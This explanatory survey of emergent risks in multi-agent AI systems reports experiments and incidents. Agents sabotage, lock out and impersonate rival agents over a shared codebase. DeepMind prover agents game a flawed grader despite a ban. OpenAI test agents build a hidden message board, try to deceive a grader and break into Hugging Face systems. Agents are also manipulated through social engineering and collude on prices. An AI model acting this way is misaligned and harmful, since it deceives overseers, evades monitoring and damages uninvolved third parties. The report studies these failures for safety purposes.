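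The model has one human overseer and two agents that decide at the same time. The agents can't communicate, their beliefs are fixed, and each knows exactly what the other believes. Letting them talk or take turns could solve the problem or make it worse. Both agents can also launch without permission in the model. If a company reserves that power for itself, it doesn't need to rely on its agents having an incentive to wait.

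Other work suggests that an agent with the right beliefs can stay corrigible when it interacts with other agents. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) worked out what a defending agent must believe about the game and about human judgement to keep asking for supervision when it faces an adversary. They studied simpler games, so their result doesn't contradict the advertising example.

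### Which feedback loops are dangerous

In December 2025, Darius and colleagues at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin, looked for risks that could affect a large part of society. They started from a classification of emergence by the computer scientist Jochen Fromm, which depends on how the whole system affects its parts:

| Fromm's type | Feedback from the whole to its parts | Example | Importance for risk |
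|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | A mechanical watch shows the time | Little |
| II, stable | Reinforcing and restraining | People correct AI-written text online before new models learn from it | Little, because the system settles |
| II, unstable | One kind only | New models learn from older models' uncorrected mistakes | High |
| III | Many loops at once | Groups on social media confirm their own opinions | Depends on the case |
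| IV | Whole new levels of organisation appear | Life and culture | Outside the study |

Fromm calls type II "weak emergence", but he uses the term differently from Bedau. For instance, the two booksellers' prices on Amazon fit Fromm's unstable type but not Bedau's definition.

The classification is useful because it directs attention to feedback loops that nothing restrains. However, Darius and colleagues seem wrong to say that restraining feedback alone also makes a system unstable. A thermostat works by restraining feedback and normally keeps a room's temperature steady. Such feedback causes swings mainly when it arrives late or is too strong.

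They then constructed two scenarios. In the first, AI agents work at several levels of an electricity network. Trading agents follow one another and make prices swing, or keep prices high without agreeing to. A mixture of different agents makes the market chaotic, and some agents develop their own ways of communicating. Simulations and experiments elsewhere have separately produced high prices and odd languages, but this scenario is hypothetical, and nobody has observed all four patterns together in a real grid.

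### A social score that nobody ordered

The second scenario concerns welfare offices, where shared signals turn into what Darius and colleagues call "implicit social scoring". They connect it with research on how AI agents develop social norms. A simplified version, with invented steps and numbers, shows how such a score could arise:

1. Five offices each use an agent to handle claims. One agent finds an error in a claimant's form and writes a note, which the other four can read.
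2. Each agent treats a note as a reason for one extra check a year.
3. More checks find more errors, and every error adds a note.
4. The agents handle claimants with many notes more slowly and cautiously, so the number of notes works as a score.

Suppose that the offices together check a claimant without notes once a year, and that one check in ten finds an error, whoever the claimant is. With five extra checks for every note, the average number of notes changes like this:

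notes next year = notes now + 0.1 × (1 + 5 × notes now)

Two equally careful claimants, one of whom starts with a single note, would on average have this many notes after five years:

| How the offices handle notes | Started with one note | Started with none |
|---|---|---|
| Share them and keep them for good | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Keep them for good but don't share them | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Share them but delete them after a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |

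The shared notes mostly record how often the offices looked at the first claimant, though they seem to confirm that this claimant is less reliable. This is Fromm's unstable type, because each note leads to more notes and nothing removes them. Most of the gap disappears when the offices work separately, so the scenario largely passes the test for emergent harm.

Neither version is evidence that agents have done this to anyone. The scenario also requires offices to let agents read one another's records and act on them, and privacy law or a careful official could prevent either. It is useful for showing where a small rule matters. In the simplified version, putting an expiry date on the notes removes the score, and nobody would have found that fix by inspecting a single agent.

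### From flash crash to flash war

The American defence analyst Paul Scharre has warned that autonomous weapons could cause a "flash war", most fully in his 2018 book *Army of None*. In this scenario, one side's system misreads an event and reacts, the other side's system treats the reaction as an attack, and the conflict escalates before a person can intervene. Scharre points out that no outside authority can pause two armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone.

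An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, applies a similar argument to computer attacks. In its scenario, one state's agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it into more networks, and another state's defending agent learns that striking back works better than only blocking attacks. Without human control, the two agents could drive each other towards attacks with real-world consequences as each follows its goal. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded the essay and published Hammond's report, so the two sources are not fully independent.

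In another version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states' cyber-defence agents in a crisis:

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Agent 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

Unlike the farmers' agents, each of these agents does best by waiting if the other waits. If an agent puts the chance that the other waits at *p*, waiting is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and acting is worth 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so waiting is better if *p* is above one third. With these invented payoffs, agents that mildly distrust each other still wait, but a message that pushes *p* below one third makes both act. Providing a reliable hotline could therefore do more good than improving the agents.

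The comparison with the Flash Crash is weak in several ways. Trading programs can buy and sell thousands of times a second, but troops, ships and most missiles take minutes or days to move. Cyber weapons are the closest match. Firms also earn money by letting programs trade on their own, while governments have strong reasons to keep control over the decision to start a war. SIPRI says the Flash Crash cost about $1 trillion, but most of that was a fall in share values that reversed within minutes. A flash war would be much less likely than another flash crash, but it would also be much worse, because deaths and the destruction of power stations can't be reversed.

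Evidence on how AI systems would behave is limited. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 simulation by Rivera and others in which language models ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even from a neutral start. Hammond and colleagues also note that AI could be better than people at avoiding escalation, because it can weigh more information and may make fewer errors of judgement. The argument that a flash war could happen is plausible, but no known war or battle began with machines reacting to one another.

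### Are these just old problems?

A sceptic can accept all these examples and still see no new kind of risk. Countries coordinate drivers by choosing which side of the road they use. Economists have studied overused wells and pastures for decades, and the remedy is often simple. A £1,500 charge for heavy pumping, for instance, would make both farmers' agents pump normally. Competition law deals with cartels, and engineers have long known that backups with a shared flaw fail together. On this view, people should improve their rules and designs, and a special theory of interacting AI would give familiar problems alarming names but add little else.

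Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that many of the risks they describe also apply to simpler systems, and they expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating. They describe most research on AI collusion as speculative or limited to simple settings. Their report leaves out nearly all the benefits of groups of agents, so it is a poor guide to whether such groups do more harm than good.

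Emergent agency is the least convincing of the seven factors. Hammond and colleagues count the German petrol stations as an example, but two programs can match each other's prices without having a collective goal. Combining two models to commit a crime is a more practical danger, though in that case the criminal supplies the goal.

The sceptic is right that most of the causes are familiar, but the usual tests can still miss them. Better communication helps agents that share a goal, but conflict and collusion come from incentives, so more capable agents may become better at both. Testing also gets harder as the number of agents grows. Twenty agents need 20 tests if each is tested alone, but they form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, each of which may behave differently. Many of those pairs would include agents from competing companies. SIPRI's researchers wrote in 2025 that no framework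 required AI laboratories to test how their agents behave with other laboratories' agents, or gave them a way to do it.

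## Experiments on groups of language-model agents, 2025–2026

By then, researchers had started to test agents in groups, though usually groups built on one company's model. Four studies published between 2025 and September 2026 reported shared habits, wasted effort, sabotage and an outbreak of cheating. A group can also fail simply because each member would have failed alone, so testing agents individually is important for judging whether their interaction caused the failure.

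### Settling on a letter

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which a journal published in 2025, had language models play a naming game based on Baronchelli's model of 2006. The standard version has 24 agents, all copies of one model, and a list of ten letters. Each round goes like this:

1. The computer picks two agents at random.
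2. Each agent chooses a letter from the list, which the computer shuffles every time.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. The computer adds the round to each agent's memory, which contains both players' choices and the scores from its last five rounds.

The instructions described a game with one partner and didn't mention a group, and nobody rewarded agreement across the group. Even so, groups built on each of the four models tested came to use a single letter, as did groups of 200 agents.

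To see which letter a group would settle on, the researchers reduced the list to Q and M. Single agents with an empty memory showed no significant preference for either letter. The researchers then ran 40 groups for each model. They also tested how easily a few added agents could overturn an established letter by always choosing the other one.

| Model | Single agents choosing M first | Groups settling on M | Stubborn agents needed to overturn M | Stubborn agents needed to overturn Q |
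|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The preference for M is clear in the three Llama models. The evidence is weaker for Claude, where the split was 26 to 14. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time.

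The bias comes from how agents react to a mixed record of successes and failures. After a successful first round, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeated its letter, and after a failure it nearly always switched to its partner's. With two letters, these habits alone would never produce agreement, because when one agent plays Q and the other plays M, both switch and the group has as many users of each letter as before.

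Agents began to favour M in the third round. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M 85 percent of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely records of earlier play, the chance of choosing M was 56 percent. Agents then encountered M more often, which made choosing it more likely to succeed, until the whole group used it.

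The claim that single agents lack the bias holds for their first choice, but the researchers found the imbalance by giving single agents specific records and counting their answers. A thorough test of one agent could therefore detect it, though it would have to cover many records. With two letters, each remembered round has four possible combinations, so five rounds have 4⁵ = 1,024. With ten letters, five rounds have 100⁵, or ten billion.

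The number of stubborn agents needed also varies widely. In similar experiments with people, about a quarter of the group was enough. Groups of Llama 2 agents abandoned M only when the stubborn agents were a two-thirds majority, while groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without outside pressure. The most alarming figure, one agent among 48, comes from only three runs. Even if all three succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as 37 percent.

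A shared preference for M over Q is harmless. The result would matter more if the convention concerned, for example, which insurance claims deserve a second look. A group could then start treating one kind of customer worse even though each agent had passed a fairness test. The study did not test conventions of that kind, and every group consisted of agents running the same model and paired at random.

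### Had the models read about the game?

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, which probably include research on coordination games. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued that the agents might be repeating patterns from this training text. They gave the game's instructions to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to make the same choice again. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one choice. A second objection was that the simulation's code favours the last letter that matched, which makes further matches more likely.

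*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports that when the models were asked whether they faced one player or a whole population, they always answered one player. It also argues that a group could not agree if every model kept repeating its first successful letter, because different pairs succeed with different letters. Knowledge of the game from training data also can't easily explain why groups prefer M or switch to the letter of a minority that never changes its choice, since a model using that knowledge would stay with the established letter.

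The reply is convincing on the bias and the minorities. Barrie and Törnberg still have a good case against treating the agents as stand-ins for people, because agents trained on text about human conventions may imitate them. The origin of a convention matters much less for harm, because a bad one does the same damage whether the agents developed it together or reproduced it from their training data.

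### Agents with email accounts

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents more realistic powers. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the assistant program that many Moltbook agents use. Each had an email account, a permanent memory, access to the chat service Discord and its own virtual computer, where it could run almost any command. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

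Most of the failures needed only one agent and a persuasive person:

- An agent called Ash gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails after he claimed to be short of time. It later gave him the text of nine of them.
- Jarvis refused to give out a social security number, but passed on the whole email that contained it.
- Ash disabled its own email program to protect a secret. The message was still on the mail provider's server.
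- Ash obeyed somebody who had copied its owner's display name and opened a new chat.

An agent with no contact with other agents could cause all of these serious security failures. Four other cases depended on several agents.

The best-known case is a long conversation between two agents. A researcher told Ash and an agent called Flux to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question. As they did so, they designed a set of rules for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a task to check for new messages indefinitely. Two versions of *Agents of Chaos* differ on how long the exchange lasted, though in either case it cost little. The February version gives "at least nine days" and about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, or very roughly 45,000 English words. A later web version gives about an hour on 8 February, until the agents stopped their own scheduled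 tasks. The hour is more credible because the web version gives the date and links to the agents' logs.

The harm in this conversation was mostly instructed, since the researcher set it up to see whether the agents would waste resources, but nobody asked for the coordination rules or the permanent task. The idea for the test came from a false alarm in which an owner saw his agents messaging back and forth and shut one down in a panic. A person had been prompting them every few messages.

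In the second case, a researcher posing as the owner of Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly refused to believe it, but they checked by asking the Discord account, and an impostor controlling that account would also have replied. They then took each other's agreement as extra confirmation. AT&T's duplicate processors gave equally little protection in 1990 because both had the same flaw.

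In the third case, a researcher attacked Ash by persuading it to adopt a written "constitution" that he could edit later. Ash followed the instructions he added about half the time, which included removing people from the chat server and trying to talk other agents into shutting down. It also sent the document to a second agent, Jarvis, without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to attack that agent too.

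In the fourth case, the interaction was helpful. Doug had learned to download research papers and taught Mira how to do it. Mira's computer was set up differently, which caused errors, and they worked through these together until Mira could download papers too.

Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one example, rather than estimate how often they do. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting strangers message an agent, so a carefully run system should be safer. The agents resisted some attacks. One refused more than 14 variations of a request that used false claims of authority to get around its safety rules.

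### Three agents, one codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a repeatable conflict between agents. Anthropic asked three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. It did 120 runs for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

With every model, the agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. They locked one another's accounts, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own work as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

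- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one gave up.
- **Truce:** all of them agreed to stop or found another solution.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going at the end.

Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, the newest of these models, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce.

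That figure is encouraging, but it doesn't reflect that in some Mythos runs, one agent won by force before it reversed its actions and negotiated. More skilled agents can also lock others out faster, so a truce after an hour may come too late for anyone who was relying on the program.

A truce between agents isn't necessarily what their users want. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to decide whose version of the program performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions. In other runs, agents explained the conflict and asked a person to decide, which is a much better outcome.

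The case only partly fits the test for emergent harm. The conflict arose from the interaction between agents, nobody asked for sabotage, and the models' makers did not intend it. But the conflicting instructions came from people, and the models' own tendencies made the conflict destructive.

### Prices and identical choices

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale price, and instructed each to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message one another privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. This is an ordinary cartel, and the messages are a written record that a court could use.

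Without private messages, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny on a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because sellers of identical goods also end up at the same price when they compete hard. The test is how far the price stays above cost, and Anthropic gives no figure for that. The experiments by Fish and colleagues, which compared prices with a competitive level, are better evidence that language models can collude without messages.

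In another group of tests, the agents made similar choices. Of 30 agents starting work on a computer game, 18 gave their copy of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

Such coincidences don't require interaction, and the jargon in Emergence World may not have required it either. Identical choices become dangerous when copies of a model share a scarce resource. In one experiment, agents managed jobs for a system of limited capacity, and many of them wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. This fits Mogul's description of thrashing. It also passes the test for emergent harm much better than the matching titles do, because an agent with the system to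 itself would have had little trouble getting its jobs through.

### Sharing facts and detecting lies

One of Anthropic's experiments includes a proper comparison with a single agent. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four pointed to the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts, and together these pointed to the right one. The agents discussed the options and then voted.

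| | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% |
| Group of four Mythos 5 agents | About 85% |
| Groups of four using other models | 17–36% |

Most groups did worse than chance (50 percent). One agent with the same facts almost always solved the problem, so the groups failed because agents either didn't share the facts or gave them too little weight once the others seemed to agree. Anthropic ran 400 trials for each model, which makes this one of the firmest results in the four studies. It also shows that a better model can greatly reduce a group failure.

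A second test measured the opposite mistake, trusting too much. An agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which regularly lied. Because the reports overlapped, the agent could in principle identify the liar. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent. The scouts were simple scripts, so the test measures how one agent handles bad information, not how a group behaves.

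It is hard to stop agents from trusting each other too much without making them trust each other too little. A more suspicious agent will catch more lies, but it may also ignore a colleague with the one fact that matters. People deal with this partly through reputations and courts, and Anthropic points out that agents have few equivalents of these.

Working together also had benefits. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to search 15 software projects for security flaws, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part alone. When both used Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. But the group used about four times as much computing, and half the flaws it found were in parts the separate agents hadn't been asked to search. In the parts both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. Both methods found the same flaw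 in only 12 cases, so using both was worthwhile.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The company has an interest in showing that newer models behave better, though it has also published results that make them look bad.

### A hundred provers and a flawed grader

Google DeepMind ran an experiment to study how agents collaborate on mathematics, and misconduct spread among the agents. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describe the experiment. Jack Clark, who writes *Import AI*, co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of DeepMind.

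The researchers gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical conjectures, some simple and others unsolved. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They had a public message board, private messages and a shared library, to which the system added every proof that passed the automatic grader. Their instructions banned cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it.

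1. **11:18.** The run began.
2. **12:15.** The agents had genuinely solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then found that the grader could be tricked into accepting a proof of something trivial in place of the real conjecture.
3. **The next 27 minutes.** The system added the false proofs to the library. Other agents studied them and copied the method, and the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

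The researchers divided the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the trick despite the ban |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and warned others, complained or stopped work |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs until no problems were left |

Of the 38 agents that noticed the trick, 24 refused to use it. The headline figure of 14 percent makes this record look worse than it is, because most of the agents that did not refuse never faced the choice.

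The group's influence is clearest in the converts. Each problem closed as soon as one agent's proof passed, so an agent working honestly could lose an hour's work to another that cheated in a minute. The converts also saw false proofs pass without penalty, and one wrote that the warning in the instructions "now appears to be a bluff". An agent working alone would not have seen others cheat or had to compete with them. Prover-theta is different, since it found the trick and used it before any other agent had.

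Some of the objections were thorough. Prover-beta examined the library, privately warned three other agents and announced that it would prove nothing more until the organisers acted. Prover-rho confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and quit. Several agents, including some that had cheated, suggested ways to fix the grader.

None of this stopped the cheating. Complaints went to an address that nobody monitored during the run. The agents also had no way to challenge a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it.

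### The case for open, monitored channels

DeepMind's researchers argue that fixing the faulty grader is not enough, because fast and persistent agents will look for another flaw. They draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared pastures and fisheries. They treat the library as a similar shared resource, which needs rules, penalties that increase with repeated offences and a way to settle disputes.

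They also want agents to communicate through channels that people and other agents can inspect. Such channels leave a record where somebody will look for it. The trick spread through the library, but the library also let prover-beta discover the fraud, and prover-rho used the message board to warn the rest. Agents that lack an official channel may build a hidden one, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

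The argument is strong on hidden channels but incomplete on the cheating. The Next Web reports that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. This is true of prover-theta, which needed no help, but much less certain for the agents that learned the trick from the library. Neither account describes a run without a library, in which there might have been far less cheating to expose.

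Openness alone also had no effect here. A person watching the complaints would have had less than half an hour to understand the problem and stop the run. Automatically pausing new additions to the library after a few objections would probably help more. That would give honest agents some power, though cheating agents could use it to block genuine proofs.

### Controls and repetition

Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe group failures that "cannot be reduced to individual agents". Testing such a claim requires comparing the group with agents that don't interact.

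Only some of the experiments allow a comparison of this kind.

| Experiment | Comparison without interaction | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Naming game | Single agents, with empty and chosen memories | 40 groups per model for the two-letter bias, 3 or 10 for stubborn minorities |
| Agents of Chaos | None | Individual incidents |
| Codebase conflict | None reported | 120 runs per model |
| Private facts | One agent with all the facts | 400 trials per model |
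| DeepMind's provers | None reported | The cheating recurred in other runs, according to The Next Web |

The missing comparison with agents working alone matters less for the codebase experiment, because an agent on its own has no rivals to lock out. It matters much more for the provers, because several agents might have found the same flaw independently as they got stuck on the hardest problems.

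DeepMind's figure of 24 percent comes from one run of 100 agents that shared a library and a message board. If prover-rho had posted its warning ten minutes earlier, dozens of them might have behaved differently. For estimating how common whistleblowing is, the run is therefore closer to a single observation than to a hundred. Anthropic's 120 separate runs support a much firmer estimate, but only for three copies of one model on one task.

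Nearly all the groups consisted of copies of the same model. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less alike, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. These differences should make identical choices less common, but they could make truces harder to reach.

A useful next experiment would be to run the same 100 DeepMind agents with no library, with a library that adds proofs only after a delay, and with one that other agents can correct. Comparing the number of false proofs in each version would show whether open channels prevent more cheating than they spread.

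## Isolated agents that found each other, summer 2026

OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skills in July 2026. Each agent was supposed to work alone, so OpenAI gave them no message board like the one DeepMind gave its mathematical agents. About 1,200 of them came to share a board they had made themselves, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

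Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), give the fullest account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both research the dangers of AI. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

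### From a note to a message board

Contact between the agents began in May, during training. According to OpenAI, one agent needed a database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in a repository from which many agents installed software: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to leave their own, turning the shared repository into a channel for direct messages.

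On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the message board, but they decided not to stop the running test. On 4 July heavy use by the agents made the repository fail. OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy, which erased the old messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks cannot be solved this way. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. Many of those stuck on impossible tasks searched the repository for a way to cheat and noticed traces of other agents' downloads there.

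Late on 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 found that it could write messages in folder names, and it asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

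### Coordinators, holds and vetoes

Within hours the group had found a way to work out the hidden codes without solving the tasks. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no automatic check of how the agents obtained the codes, so they could simply have handed them in. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automatic grader would check. Hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive this grader, and they passed the mistaken belief on to newcomers along with everything else they had learned.

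PHASEONE10841 had a limited budget left when a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget appeared on the board. PHASEONE10841 gave its notes to the newcomer, which became the group's most important coordinator. While active, the newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

The agents also developed rules and tools as problems came up:

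| Problem | What the agents did | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Agents overwrote one another's files | They named an owner for each file and posted "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop others | Often well, though some agents ignored a hold |
| The main list of messages grew to 14 megabytes | At least two agents separately thought of personal mailboxes | The first mailbox stayed empty, but the idea later spread |
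| One agent accidentally posted under another's name | At least 19 agents began to sign messages cryptographically | One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature |

In one team, a file disappeared while its owner wasn't answering. Another agent had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The agent with the copy looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The same custom of acting after a countdown unless someone objected worked badly when an agent proposed a riskier step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections.

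Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Coordinators looked for volunteers that were near the end of their budgets or believed the grader would reject them anyway. One agent agreed to try something that might crash it permanently, and it never posted again. Within ten minutes, others warned everyone not to repeat the test. Another agent had a large budget left and hesitated, but after others pressed it, it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

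These experiments gave the group information that no agent could have collected alone, such as what happens after an agent hands in its work and shuts down. Wijk and colleagues are less sure how much the rest of the coordination helped. By 13 July the group still hadn't found a general way to deceive the imagined grader.

### The turn to Hugging Face

The agents aimed to find records at Hugging Face that would show how the grader worked. Many had no clear idea how an attack would help them. On the morning of 11 July, one agent reported a first success. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. They divided the work into "lanes", and several new coordinators assigned agents to the lanes.

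At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped too. The investigators don't know why, though they suspect an outside process ended the runs. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Selection or influence?

Two things could explain why so many agents joined. The board may have attracted agents that were already inclined to cheat, or contact with the group may have made agents behave worse.

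The figure of 90 percent doesn't apply to agents in general, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way round its task. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, a low reading of "tens of thousands", the 700 attackers were 3.5 percent of them. That share doesn't measure how many agents would attack if they had the chance either, because most never found the board.

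Earlier behaviour also supports selection. On 13 May, just as the first notes were starting to spread, an agent in training used somebody else's access to search Hugging Face for a missing file, and it didn't need a large group to do so.

But selection can't explain the sudden rise on 11 July. The investigators' figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, so the rise didn't come from a new kind of agent arriving. Instead, one agent had announced a success that others could build on. This is certainly an effect of interaction, although the agent was sharing an opportunity, not necessarily persuading others to take it.

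The agents' reasoning contains some evidence of persuasion. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That agent gave one reason that it would have had alone and one that it could only have had in a group. Wijk and colleagues also had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

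| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

So most of these agents had a selfish reason to join, and only a minority mentioned orders or loyalty. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and an agent's stated reasons may leave out its real motives.

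The sacrifices are much better evidence of influence, since an agent alone has nobody to sacrifice itself for. The agents could also restrain one another. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this as "social engineering" (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed.

Selection probably explains which agents were on the board, and shared discoveries explain how the attack grew so fast. Peer pressure played a part in some cases, but its total effect is unknown. One could measure it by giving the same model the same impossible task with three different boards: one with only technical information, one that also showed other agents joining in, and one that showed them objecting. Nobody can currently do this with the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated it.

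Almost no agents objected, whereas most of DeepMind's agents that noticed cheating had refused to join in. The investigators describe one agent that declined to take part in the attack. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others had no obvious way to reach anyone.

The attack only partly fits the test for emergent harm. Its size depended on the agents interacting, but they were breaking their instructions, so they weren't doing what OpenAI had built them to do.

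### The conditions that people had set

Several human decisions made the attack more likely. The agents had impossible tasks, long running times and a shared repository that didn't separate one user from another. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had also run the test without some of its usual protections. Anderson's commentary for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that the company had switched off monitoring and used models with "reduced cyber refusals", which were less likely to turn down requests to hack.

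OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. This is plausible, but recognising a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In June, staff saw agents using a message board and let the test continue. The company says the leaders responsible for such incidents didn't grasp the importance of the message board even after the failure in July.

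Training may have mattered too. OpenAI trained the research model while the first, unintended message board existed, so the model may have learned to look for one. According to Anderson, the company also believes it made agents more deferential by training them as "subagents", which carry out tasks for a coordinating agent. That would help explain why some agents took orders from strangers on the board. One agent wrote, "We should obey collective." This explanation has yet to be tested by comparing the model with a similar one that hasn't had this training, and Wijk and colleagues were not allowed to investigate how the behaviour arose.

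### Damage to outsiders

Hugging Face had no part in the test. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, copied four private code repositories and reached some internal data. The agents also used login details belonging to customers of Hugging Face and other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they got into the systems of a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and a user's account on another service.

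OpenAI notified Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The harm was social as well as technical, because it affected companies and users who had not agreed to take part and couldn't have known whose agents they were dealing with. The damage figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in how serious the incident looks. The independent investigation's scope did not include assessing the extent of the break-in.

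### Six days and a thousand pages

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for their analysis and could remove confidential information from their report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

They picked 100 messages from the board at random and could match 99 to an agent whose transcript they had. It was much harder to understand what the agents were doing, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens and the messages were in a shorthand that made little sense without the surrounding context. Other agents often seemed to understand the shorthand at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks.

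The researchers therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers found no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", after the slang for poor AI-generated work.

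The existence of the board, the large number of messages and the break-in are therefore well established. The counts of motives and the claims about what agents almost never did are less certain. If a model missed a few attempts to warn people, the correct count would be "a few" rather than "none", though the general picture probably wouldn't change.

### A German wiki and a British test

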